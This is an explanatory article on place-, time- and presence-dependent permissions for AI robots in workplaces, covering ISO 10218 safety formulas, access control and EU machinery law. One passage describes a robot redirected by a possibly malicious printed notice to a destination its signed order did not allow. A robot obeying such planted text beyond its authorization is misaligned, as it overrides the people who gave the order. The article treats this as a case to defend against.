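# Permissions that change with place, time and people for AI robots in shared workplaces

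## Why a safe action can still be one the robot may not take

Context-dependent permissions for robots are rules that allow an action in some places, at some times or around some people, and forbid it otherwise. People often follow such rules at work. For example, a cleaner with a key to the server room may use it only after hours, and a trainee pharmacist may open the controlled-drugs cabinet only when a senior colleague is there. For a long time, industrial robots rarely needed such rules because most repeated one motion in one spot behind a fence. That is changing as robots run by general AI models work alongside people and take on varied jobs assigned in ordinary language.

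### What the fence and the program used to settle

The Technical Manual of OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, describes how a conventional installation works. A technician holds a teach pendant, a portable control unit, and steps the arm through its task in manual mode. Every part of the machine moves at 250 millimetres per second or less, since the technician may be within its reach. Everyone then leaves, and the robot runs the stored program automatically. Limiting devices restrict the arm's reach, and barriers, interlocked gates (which stop the machine when someone opens them) or presence sensors guard the remaining space. The operator should never have access to the hazard during automatic operation.

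Under that arrangement, nobody had to write a rule against entering the solvent store, because the robot was bolted to the floor and its program contained no such movement. An engineer could predict its motion by reading the program, as long as the workpiece and surroundings stayed the same. The installation did have one permission that depended on people. A switch on the gate's hinge let the arm run at full speed only while the gate stayed shut.

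When a robot picks its own steps, no one can read a program beforehand to see which steps it will take. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) makes this point about AI agents, programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal, and extends it to robots. Wei and Xiong argue that sixty years of computer access control rested on the assumption that trusted code fixes in advance which requests a program will make. An agent writes its requests as it goes and revises them when its plan changes. This makes it hard to follow the standard advice to grant a program only the permissions it needs, because those needs depend on a plan that does not exist yet. Two plans for reaching the same goal can also require quite different permissions. A robot sent for a can of thinner might take one from a trolley in the aisle or go into the solvent store for it, and the worker who wanted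 the thinner may not care which.

Robots with bodies suited to varied work are already in car factories. In 2025, a humanoid robot at BMW Group's Spartanburg plant did one job, placing sheet-metal parts for welding, and moved more than 90,000 of them. For Leipzig, the company chose AEON, a wheeled humanoid that can carry different hands, grippers and scanning tools, and planned to use it in both battery assembly and component manufacturing. The Leipzig pilot had begun by June, according to dpa-AFX's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026).

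### A factory floor with four rules

Suppose a factory runs a robot of roughly that build, with wheels, two arms and cameras. One wide aisle runs the length of the building, and people and carts use it day and night. The break room is at the near end, beside the entrance. Halfway along stands the parts cage, a locked wire enclosure for expensive components. The solvent store, a small room with its own door, opens off the far end. Workers give the robot jobs by speaking or typing, and the factory's owner has set four rules:

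1. The robot may drive in the aisle at any hour, but more slowly near people.
2. It may enter the solvent store only from 22:00 to 06:00, and only when nobody is inside.
3. It may open the locked parts cage only while a named supervisor stands beside it.
4. It may not record video in the break room while anyone is there.

A *permission* is one allowed kind of action and the conditions under which the robot may take it. "May use the gripper" would be too broad to be much use, since the robot closes its fingers the same way to lift a cup or open the cage. A permission's *context* is the facts it depends on, which on this floor are the robot's location, the time and the people present. A *zone* is a mapped area with its own permissions or limits, such as the aisle or the break room. A *presence condition* requires that a person, or a particular person, is or is not in a stated area.

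*Authority* is the whole set of actions the robot may take for someone at a given moment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which uses an automated trader as its example, also ties authority to the person served, the agent and the time, and separates it from the decision on any single request. An agent can lose part of its authority and keep the rest. For example, a trading agent may lose the right to execute trades on its own but keep the right to analyse and recommend them. Similarly, at 06:00 the factory robot loses its authority in the solvent store but keeps its authority in the aisle.

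At 21:50 a worker sends the robot to the solvent store for a can of thinner. The robot can find the room, turn the handle and lift the can, but it may not go in at that hour. By 22:05 the permitted hours have begun, but a colleague is inside stacking drums, so the robot still may not enter. When the colleague leaves at 22:20, the robot may enter. If the colleague steps back in at 22:21, the permission lapses. Neither the rules nor the robot's skills have changed. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed set of tests for robot systems, distinguishes between what a robot "can do" and what it "may do". It counts opening a restricted door or entering a prohibited zone as a failure of governance even when the robot carries out the movement perfectly.

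People enter these rules in two opposite ways. In the solvent store and the break room, a person's presence makes an action forbidden. At the parts cage, a person's presence makes an action allowed. Computer security has had both kinds for years. *Prox-RBAC*, an access-control language in which decisions depend on where other people are, gives the example of a government system that blocks a sensitive document if any civilians are present. A shop might do the reverse and let an employee prepare a bank deposit only with a supervisor there. (The aisle rule is milder than either: people nearby change how fast the robot may drive and leave the permission to drive in place.)

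Whether a person's presence permits or forbids an action matters most when the robot is unsure who is there. The cautious assumption is that somebody might be inside the solvent store, but that the supervisor might be absent from the parts cage. No single default is therefore cautious everywhere on this floor. A robot set to assume people are present when in doubt would open the cage even if nobody was there. The robot also needs different facts for each rule. It must reliably establish that the solvent store is empty, since anyone's presence rules out the action, whereas at the cage it must identify the supervisor, because other employees don't count.

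Traditional robot safeguards mostly forbid or slow a robot's motion when a person is present. The closest they come to the cage rule is the enabling device on a teach pendant, a switch that the technician must hold for the arm to move. Even this device detects only that the switch is being held and doesn't check who is holding it.

### Safe and authorized

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), which proposes checking a robot's actions against a signed mission, describes a delivery robot ordered to carry a package from Desk A to Room 101. On the way, its camera picks up a sign that gives the destination as Room 103. The robot drives to Room 103, hits nothing and stays under every speed limit. A check that looks only for physical danger would allow this, even though the user approved a delivery to Room 101.

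In the hospital version, the robot is carrying medicine to Nurse Station 101 when it reads a printed notice that the station has closed and packages should go to Station 103. The notice might be malicious or out of date, but even if it is true, the robot is not allowed to follow it. The robot can use the notice as information about the corridor, but the notice cannot change an order signed by a person with the right to give it. The robot may stop, ask the operator, or accept a newly signed order for Station 103.

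The paper defines safety and authorization separately. Let *s* be the state of the robot and its surroundings, *t* the time and *a* an action. The safety function S(*s*, *a*) equals 1 if the action is safe in that state and 0 if it is not. The set Π(*s*, *t*) contains every action the mission allows in that state at that time, and *a* is authorized if it belongs to this set. The delivery to Room 103 is safe at every step, but it is not in Π. Chepuri and Srivastava treat progress as a separate question, since a robot that stands still all day may pass both tests without doing any useful work.

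On the factory floor, physical safety and permission can conflict. A robot that records in the break room moves nothing and touches nobody, but it may still be forbidden to record there. The parts cage is probably physically safest to open at three in the morning, when no one is near it, but the rule forbids opening it then. The owner requires a supervisor to stand there as a witness, and accepts some added physical risk because this puts a person within reach of two moving arms.

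The reverse case, an approved action that has become dangerous, is older than AI robots. In January 1979 Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant, went into an automated storage area after something had gone wrong with the system. According to the appeal ruling in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, a transfer vehicle struck him from behind on the third level and crushed him. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) describes a one-ton robot that went on working, and says this was reportedly the first time a robot killed a human. Nobody had written permissions for the machine in the modern sense, but Ford had installed it to carry parts through the racks, and that work became lethal when a man stepped into its path.

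OSHA lists an accident with a similar structure. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. This restored the signal, which let the robot resume its programmed path, and it struck the worker. On the example floor, the supervisor might stand beside the cage as the rule demands, then lean in to check a shelf just as the robot pulls the door. The robot has to stop even though the action is authorized.

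The line between safety and permission can seem artificial. The empty-room condition on the solvent store already looks like a safety rule, and an owner could write every physical hazard into the permissions, so that the robot may open the cage only while the supervisor is there and nobody's hand is in the way. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, places both concerns at one boundary, before an action reaches the hardware. There the system would have to establish that its picture of the world is reliable, that the action is physically feasible and meets the task's constraints, and that someone can reconstruct the decision later. Chepuri and Srivastava prefer two independent checks, partly because separate reasons are easier to audit and partly because a single AI model handling both could be misled about both at once.

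A further reason for a factory to keep safety limits and permissions apart is that different people answer for them. A stopping distance comes from a risk assessment, and a shift manager should not be able to waive it. The owner chooses the supervisor at the cage, and that choice may change from one week to the next. However a factory arranges the checks, they have to happen before the robot moves. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a coding agent works inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer that limits what its mistakes can affect. A robot's physical actions can't be contained this way, and many can't be undone.

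### Three bodies of work

Collaborative-robot standards come from the engineers who used to specify fences around robots. A collaborative application is an installation designed for people and a moving robot to share a space, and the main document is ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that the 2025 edition includes requirements for robots meant for such applications. A compliant installation no longer needs a fence. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions (control functions, such as a monitored speed limit, whose failure would raise the risk of injury) can protect people instead. According to the same article, the standard defines a "robot application" to include the gripper or tool, the workpiece, the intended use and the task program.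 That definition is hard to apply to a machine that gets a new task every ten minutes, and EU machinery law similarly ties self-learning machines to a defined task and movement space. Robots on wheels raise another difficulty, because the scope text in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* excludes hazards from mobility when a robot is mounted on a mobile platform.

Access control is the branch of computer security that governs who may do what to which thing, and under what conditions. Wei and Xiong trace it to the 1960s and 1970s, when it used tables of subjects, objects and rights. In the 1990s it moved to roles, so that an administrator could grant rights to "supervisor" once instead of to forty people. Attribute-based access control added circumstances. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), writing for the US standards agency NIST, define it as a decision that weighs attributes of the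 subject, the object, the operation and in some cases the environment against written rules. Time and place fit naturally among the environment attributes. A related line of work, usage control, requires authorization to remain valid throughout use, as the word "while" in the cage rule implies. Attribute-based systems generally assume that their attributes are up to date, which is much harder to ensure for whether anyone is behind the drums in the solvent store than for a user's job title.

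Robot foundation models are large trained models that turn camera images and language instructions into plans or movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) contrasts them with most existing robots, which run narrow, repetitive sequences that people program in advance or steer remotely. Google DeepMind's system uses two kinds of model. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, outputs movement commands directly. A planning model talks with people, breaks the job into steps and passes each step on. When told to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf, a humanoid walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it in the bin. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers can give the planning model a VLA or a navigation system as tools to call. In the demonstration, a four-legged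 robot fetches popcorn on request. The system does not include the factory owner's four rules until somebody adds them to the model's instructions, its training data or a separate check on the tools it calls.

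## What the ISO collaborative-robot standards allow when people are near

Under the first rule on the factory floor, the robot must drive more slowly near people. To apply this rule, an engineer needs to know how close a person must be before the robot slows down, and what speed is slow enough. ISO 10218 contains methods for working out both, at least for robot arms. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for integrators, who combine a robot with its tools, sensors and surroundings into a working installation.

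### Why the robot itself is no longer "collaborative"

ISO revised Part 1 of ISO 10218 and issued the first Part 2 in 2011. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the 2011 and 2025 editions clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. They found that the 2011 edition named four ways for people and robots to work in a shared space but gave integrators almost no detail on how to do it. ISO supplied the detail in 2016 in a separate 33-page technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. New editions of both parts came out in February 2025, and most of the specification's content moved into Part 2. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

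The new editions drop the term "collaborative robot". The introduction to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) explains that collaboration relates to the application and not the robot alone, so integrators can validate only an application as collaborative. The change makes sense because much of the danger comes from the job. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. Buyers used to be able to rely on an arm's "collaborative" label for part of the risk assessment, but under the new wording the same arm needs a new assessment when someone fits it with a blade.

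Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes. In a Class I robot, the arm weighs no more than 10 kilograms, exerts no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. A robot that exceeds any of these limits belongs to Class II. The factory robot is almost certainly in Class II, since just holding up a full five-litre can of thinner would use most of the 50 newtons.

The 2025 edition also covers cybersecurity, which the 2011 edition did not. Someone who could raise a robot's speed limit over the network would defeat the protection it provides. Manufacturers and integrators must assess the threats to a robot's controls. If an attack could put people at risk, the measures include user authentication, encrypted communication and a checksum for safety settings, which is a short number computed from the settings that changes if anyone alters them.

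### How reliably a limit must hold

A speed limit doesn't protect people if the component enforcing it fails unnoticed, so engineers give each safety function a performance level (PL) from a (lowest) to e (highest). ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related machine controls, defines these levels by the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. At PL d, the probability must be below one in a million, equivalent to roughly one dangerous failure in 114 years of continuous operation. At PL b, it must be below one in 100,000, or roughly one failure in 11 years.

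The performance level (PL) applies to the whole chain, from the scanner that detects a person to the brakes that stop the arm. It doesn't cover whether somebody chose the right limit, so a PL d speed monitor will reliably enforce a wrong speed limit if it is set to one.

A designer finds the level a function needs by considering how badly its failure could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. The function needs PL a if the injury would be slight and the hazard is rare and avoidable, and PL e if the injury would be serious and the hazard is frequent and hard to avoid. Suppose the factory robot's arm could crush a hand against the cage door, but people seldom reach in there. The function that prevents this needs PL d if they could not pull back in time, and PL c if they could easily do so.

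The 2011 edition set PL d for safety functions in general, unless a risk assessment justified another level. The new Part 2 lists a default level for each function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by Matthias Umbreit, a member of the ISO robotics committee, gives examples. The emergency stop needs PL c. The function that holds a robot to reduced speed needs PL d, as does the protective stop, which a safeguard such as a light curtain triggers automatically. Designers may depart from a default if they carry out and document a more thorough risk assessment. Umbreit describes the annex with these levels as informative (advisory), but ISO's table of contents marks it as normative (binding). For Class I robots, the usual requirement drops to PL b.

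Part 1 now spells out several functions that matter for a robot among people. A monitored standstill checks that a robot stopped with its motors powered stays still. A restart interlock, the protection missing in the sensor-cleaning accident on OSHA's list, keeps the robot from moving again until someone deliberately resets it. Other functions limit how long and how far a robot can travel after a stop command, and the calculation of a safe distance depends on both.

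### Hand, distance and force

The 2025 edition describes three ways to run a collaborative application. Each uses a few facts about the people nearby. These facts form a context, although the standard doesn't use the word that way.

In *hand-guided control*, a person takes hold of the arm and leads it. *Trends of Human-Robot Collaboration in Industry Contexts* describes the arm as yielding to the person's push. The robot's permission to move depends on whether an operator is holding and steering the arm. As with the parts-cage rule, the robot moves because a person is there, but under hand-guided control that person can be anyone.

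In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot slows as a person approaches and stops before they can touch. Its permitted speed depends on the gap between them and how quickly that gap could close. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and a warning field around it. The robot runs at normal speed while both fields are clear and stops when someone enters the inner one. When someone is only in the warning field, the robot's speed increases linearly with their distance. For example, if the fields end at 1.2 and 3.2 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 2.2 metres away. Only the nearest person's distance counts, so ten people standing at 2.2 metres have the same effect as one.

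In *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch people as long as the force and pressure stay below set limits. Whether a contact is allowed depends on which part of the body the robot could touch, with what surface, and whether the person could move away.

The older documents listed a fourth method, in which a person entering the shared space makes the robot stop and stay still under monitoring. The new Part 2 keeps this monitored standstill as a safety function but no longer gives it its own section among the collaborative methods.

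### Working out the separation distance

The formula for the separation distance comes from ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO has moved the calculation into Annex L of the new Part 2, where it is binding. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set it out as follows:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

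- **S_h** is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and comes to a stop.
- **S_r** is how far the robot moves during its reaction time, before it begins to brake.
- **S_s** is how far the robot moves while braking.
- **C** is the intrusion distance, meaning how far part of a body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- **Z_d** is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
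- **Z_r** is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

Suppose a person walks straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The intrusion distance is 0.20 metres, and the two position uncertainties total 0.07 metres. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then takes 0.3 seconds to stop from 1.0 metre per second, or 0.1 seconds from 0.25 metres per second. If it brakes at a constant rate, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, an approximation that *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) also uses.

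| Term | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.32 m |
| S_r | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 m |
| S_s | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m | ½ × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0125 m |
| C | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | 0.07 m | 0.07 m |
| **S** | **1.16 m** | **about 0.63 m** |

Cutting the robot's speed to a quarter reduces the distance by a little less than half. The person's own walking makes up more than half of the total in both columns, and slowing the robot helps mainly because it stops sooner, which leaves the person less time to walk. The last 0.27 metres don't depend on the robot's speed, and only better sensing can reduce them.

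The same relation gives a speed limit for any distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) states it in this form:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a·(S − D)) − a·T_r − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed, T_r the reaction time, *a* the robot's braking rate and D the fixed allowance, which is 0.27 metres in this example. If the robot brakes at a constant 3.3 metres per second squared, which matches the left-hand column, it may move at 1.0 metre per second when the gap is 1.16 metres. The limit falls to about 0.56 metres per second at 0.80 metres, and at 0.43 metres the robot must already have stopped.

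These results depend heavily on the input values. When an installation can't measure how fast people are moving, the engineer assumes 1.6 metres per second at separations above half a metre and 2.0 below, where the higher figure allows for a hand reaching out, according to Bricher and Müller's *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (2025). DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, also assumes a walking speed of 1.6 for three-dimensional detection zones. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* used 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small, which gave a separation distance of about 0.35 metres. At 1.6 it would have been about 0.53. Neither walking speed covers someone running down the aisle at 3 metres per second, who would travel 1.2 metres, more than the entire separation distance in the left-hand column, in the 0.4 seconds the robot needs to stop from full speed.

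The intrusion distance depends on how small an object the sensor can detect. For light curtains, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the rule C = 8 × (d − 14), where C is the intrusion distance and d is the detection capability, both in millimetres. A curtain that can detect an object 39 millimetres wide needs an intrusion distance of 200 millimetres, the value in the example. A coarser curtain would let an arm reach further before detecting it.

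The robot's current distance from a person can also make the situation seem safer than it is. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that the gap may shrink considerably while the robot brakes. The paper's controller predicts the smallest gap that will occur as the robot stops and limits the robot accordingly. A simpler system gets its safety margin by assuming that the person keeps approaching at constant speed, so it slows the robot even for someone walking away.

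All of this is only a guide for the factory's aisle, because the standards for mobile robots cover hazards from a moving base. The calculation applies more directly to the two arms when the robot is parked and working at a shelf or the cage.

### When contact is allowed

Power and force limiting is based on how much contact a human body can tolerate. ISO distinguishes *quasi-static contact*, in which the robot traps a body part against something, from *transient contact*, in which the robot hits a person who can recoil. Trapping is usually worse because the force continues until the robot lets go.

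The 2016 specification lists limits for 29 body regions, based on the onset of pain. When a robot traps a body part, the force limit is 65 newtons on the face, 140 on the hand and fingers, and 220 on the thigh and knee. The hand limit doubles to 280 for a brief knock. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO kept the values when it moved them into Annex M of the new Part 2. That annex is formally advisory, but the binding text refers to it, so an integrator can hardly ignore it.

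Each body region also has a pressure limit, so whether a robot may touch someone can depend on what it is carrying. A flat, padded arm that presses on a hand with 140 newtons spreads the load, whereas the corner of a metal part concentrates the same force on a few square millimetres. Umbreit notes that pressure therefore matters most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, and force for contact over a large area.

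Force limits, like distances, convert into speed limits. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning* gives this formula for a free collision:

v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

F_max is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the body region, m_r the moving mass of the robot and m_h the mass of the body part. Suppose a robot has a moving mass of 10 kilograms and the force limit is 280 newtons for both the hand and the chest. If the hand weighs 0.6 kilograms and has a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the robot may hit it at up to about 1.36 metres per second. If the chest moves as a mass of 40 kilograms and has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, the limit is about 0.63 metres per second. The limit is higher for the hand partly because it is light enough to be knocked aside, while the torso mostly stays where it is. Neither result holds for a trapped hand, and a sharp edge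 could require a lower speed in both cases.

For approval, the new Part 2 requires integrators to measure the forces and pressures of possible contacts, not just calculate them, and to assess contact with the face and head specifically. The permitted force and pressure values may change. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016) includes a note that they were expected to evolve, and DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a successor project on biomechanical thresholds that began in June 2025.

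An installation can combine distance monitoring with limits on contact force. Bricher and Müller used a depth camera and image-recognition models to detect people and, in some versions, individual body parts. When someone came close, the robot kept working but slowed to a speed at which contact would stay within the limits. On a screwdriving task, this shortened the work cycle by up to 15 percent compared with conventional safety equipment. This was a feasibility study with few participants and no certified safety system, so it is better evidence of how much finer sensing might improve productivity than of whether a factory could rely on it.

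### The same limit for the supervisor and a stranger

Neither speed formula includes the person's identity, their job or the time of day. In the example, the robot can move at no more than 1.0 metre per second when a person is 1.16 metres away, whether that person is the named supervisor, a new temporary worker or an intruder.

The sensors often don't distinguish people from other objects, which is much easier than recognizing a particular person. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that existing monitoring systems treat an automated cart like an operator. They propose using thermal cameras to tell the two apart, so that the robot can keep working at speed when a cart drives past.

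At 21:50 the solvent store is empty, so under distance monitoring the robot may enter and run at full speed, even though the owner's rule bars it until 22:00. Part 2 also excludes use in potentially explosive environments, and solvent vapour may well make the store one.

The parts-cage permission requires a supervisor beside the robot, but speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm when a person is close. With the figures above, the arm could move at only about 0.27 metres per second with a supervisor 0.6 metres away, and at 0.43 metres it would stop and the door would not move. The factory could paint a spot on the floor about 1.2 metres away and define "beside" as standing on it, or it could switch to power and force limiting and let the arm work slowly within reach of the supervisor. Both options take some planning, and neither establishes that the person standing there is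 the required supervisor.

The break-room rule has nothing to do with force or distance, so these limits don't apply to it.

The standard deals less clearly with whether someone approved the task. It treats the task program as part of the application, and Part 2 lists 22 kinds of task that an integrator must consider, up from 10 in 2011, including changes to the application. But integrators consider these tasks when an installation is planned or altered. A worker who asks for a can of thinner at 21:50 may set off a sequence of movements that the integrator never considered, and the separation formula gives the same distance whether or not the worker had the right to ask.

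### What risk assessment and site rules are meant to cover

There are good reasons to keep identity out of the formulas. A robot arm moving at a given speed does much the same damage to a visitor's hand as to a supervisor's. A limit that applies to everybody can't fail because a camera mistook one employee for another, and a system that treats every moving object as a person wastes some time but errs on the side of safety. The ISO 10218 series also assumes that the people around the robot are working adults and that the site keeps the public out or restricts its access. The site therefore partly controls who may be near the robot, through reception desks, locked doors and safety training.

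The formulas are only one part of the standard, which also requires an integrator to carry out a full risk assessment that includes foreseeable misuse. That assessment might conclude, for instance, that nobody should open the parts cage alone, and the instruction handbook could then include that rule. Operating modes restrict what a robot may do during setup, program checking and normal production, and each mode has its own activation conditions. The rules on remote control set conditions for taking over a robot and give priority to the controls on site. Together with the authentication requirements, these provisions cover who may command or reconfigure a robot, but not who is standing next to it.

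The site's own procedures are supposed to cover much of the rest. A shift manager can tell staff not to use the solvent store before 22:00, issue the cage key to one supervisor and put a notice on the break-room door. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that a new American standard for mobile robots deals specifically with the user's duties in daily operation.

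This division of labour works well when a trained person chooses each job and knows where it will take the robot. It works less well when the robot chooses, because the worker who asks for thinner may know the rule about the solvent store but not that the robot plans to go there instead of to the trolley in the aisle. As a result, no one applies the procedure to the robot's choice, even though they haven't ignored it. An integrator could reduce the problem by approving a fixed set of tools, loads, areas and speeds in advance and rejecting any job that goes beyond them. That would be a sensible start for this factory, although the list of approved areas would still need to change at 22:00 and whenever someone walked into the store.

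Part 1 does provide for software limits on where a robot may move and for dynamic limits that change during operation, and such conditions could be attached to these. An integrator could keep the arms out of the cage until a signal confirms that the supervisor is there. The factory would still have to decide what produces the signal, how long it remains valid and how far to trust it. If a false signal could put someone within reach of a fast-moving arm, the badge reader or camera that produces it is part of a safety function and must meet that function's performance level. If the only possible harm is the loss of expensive parts, the risk of injury doesn't determine a performance level for the check, and the owner has to decide how reliable it should be.

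## What the law and the mobile-robot standards say about task, space and supervision

From 20 January 2027, a company that puts a new factory robot on the European market, or builds one for its own use, must comply with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. ISO standards are generally voluntary, but the Regulation is law throughout the EU. It also comes closer than ISO 10218 to addressing authority, because it limits what some robots may do, where they may go and what a remote supervisor may order. Most of its duties apply to manufacturers, and Article 5 lets member states make their own rules for protecting workers who use machinery.

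The technical requirements, set out in Annex III, are mandatory. If current technology cannot meet an objective, the manufacturer must get as close to it as possible.

### The defined task and movement space

Section 1.2.1 of the annex, on control systems, has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work at varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space".

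The Regulation doesn't specify how narrow the definition has to be. Both "fetching and carrying items of up to five kilograms" and "moving door panels from rack 4 to the welding jig" might qualify as tasks. The maker of a general-purpose robot has a reason to prefer the broad version, since the robot could then take on more jobs. However, the manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover the whole intended use, which is harder with a broader definition. The same applies to the movement space. If the manufacturer defines it as the whole building, a robot that enters the solvent store at 21:50 is still inside it. A manufacturer could define a space that shrinks at certain hours, but the clause doesn't require this.

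Section 1.2.1 also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot that has passed people in the aisle a thousand times without incident may not raise its own speed limit, and a shift manager may not raise it to save time. The owner could still replace the named supervisor at the parts cage, since that probably creates no hazard.

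The annex requires that self-evolving machines can be corrected "at all times" so that they stay safe, but it doesn't define what counts as a correction. A stop button alone may not be enough, since it ends a movement without changing the behaviour that led to it.

The same machines must be able to record data on how their safety software makes decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. A separate log of interventions and safety-software versions must cover five years. Both records are kept only so that a national authority can check compliance. They would help explain why the robot failed to slow down in the aisle, but the factory would need its own log to find out who sent it for thinner.

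Another clause, section 1.1.6, requires self-evolving machines, where relevant, to tell operators what they are going to do and why, in a form people can understand. The worker who asks for thinner does not know that the robot plans to get it from the solvent store. A robot that announced "I am going to the solvent store" would give the worker a chance to object.

Section 1.1.9 requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any changes to its software or configuration. A zone map that sets the robot's speed limits would presumably count as safety-critical data. Many position papers asked for a delay to the cybersecurity provisions, but the European Commission foresaw no delay, according to the draft minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

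### Operators and supervisors

Some machines have several operating modes that need different safeguards, such as normal production and maintenance with a guard open. Section 1.2.5 requires a selector that locks in each position, or another method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. The second option, which could be a code known only to maintenance technicians, resembles role-based access control.

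The EU Regulation and the factory's third rule use "supervisor" in different senses. In the Regulation, a supervisor is the person responsible for overseeing autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work without an operator constantly involved. The supervisor works at a distance, through a "supervisory function" that receives information and alerts from the machine and sends it a few orders.

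Under Section 3.2.4, the supervisor may use the supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These orders are available only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and its protective devices are working. If the robot gets stuck in the aisle, a supervisor in the control room could check the camera feed and send it to its charging bay, but could not use the same function to make it open the parts cage.

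The section ends by requiring that the machinery be unable to operate when the supervisory function is not active. Because the definition describes the surveillance as "non permanent", this probably means that the connection must be live and a responsible person must be reachable, but that person need not watch the robot continuously. The text is unclear on this point, and the whole requirement applies only "where relevant".

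Under section 3.3, a supervisor's order doesn't override the robot's safety functions, which the machine must carry out by itself. If the supervisor presses start while someone is kneeling in front of the wheels, the robot has to stay where it is.

Section 3.3.3 gives two ways to protect people from an autonomous mobile machine, and the machine must use one or both, depending on the risk assessment. It can work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or it can carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. The factory's aisle is open to everyone, so the robot needs detection there. The solvent store has walls and a door, and could become an enclosed zone if opening the door stopped the robot. However, this would not detect someone who was already behind the drums when the robot went in.

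### Does a model with frozen weights evolve?

Several of these clauses apply only to machines with self-evolving behaviour, a term the Regulation does not define. Most AI models learn during training by adjusting millions or billions of numbers called weights. The developer then usually freezes the weights, so the model learns nothing further in use. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether such a model is self-evolving.

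Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it is. It says the risk comes from the machine having learned its behaviour, no matter when it did so. Unlike a conventional safety system, a frozen network that detects anomalies still reacts to patterns it wasn't trained on. Intertek sells AI assurance services and would gain business from a broad reading, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

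The wording gives some support to the narrower view. Annex III requires manufacturers to assess hazards they can foresee, at the time of sale, as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. That phrase fits a robot that keeps learning on the factory floor much better than one whose weights stay fixed. The Regulation's list of high-risk products also refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches". If every trained model were self-evolving, the lawmakers could have written only "machine learning". A defender of the broad view could reply that "using machine learning approaches" merely explains how the behaviour arises.

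According to the European Parliament's summary, six categories of machinery need third-party assessment. They include safety components with self-evolving behaviour, and machines with such systems built in, if machine learning performs a safety function. On the broad reading, a trained vision system that stops the robot when it detects a person would need this assessment. If a conventional laser scanner stops the robot and the trained model only chooses its next step, these two categories probably don't apply on either reading.

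The limit on task and movement space is broader, because it applies to self-evolving machines whether or not the learned part performs a safety function. On the narrow reading of "self-evolving", it would not cover a robot run by a frozen vision-language-action model, though it is the clause that comes closest to limiting such a robot's authority. The general duties to prevent hazards would still apply, but they would not forbid the robot to enter the wrong room when doing so is harmless.

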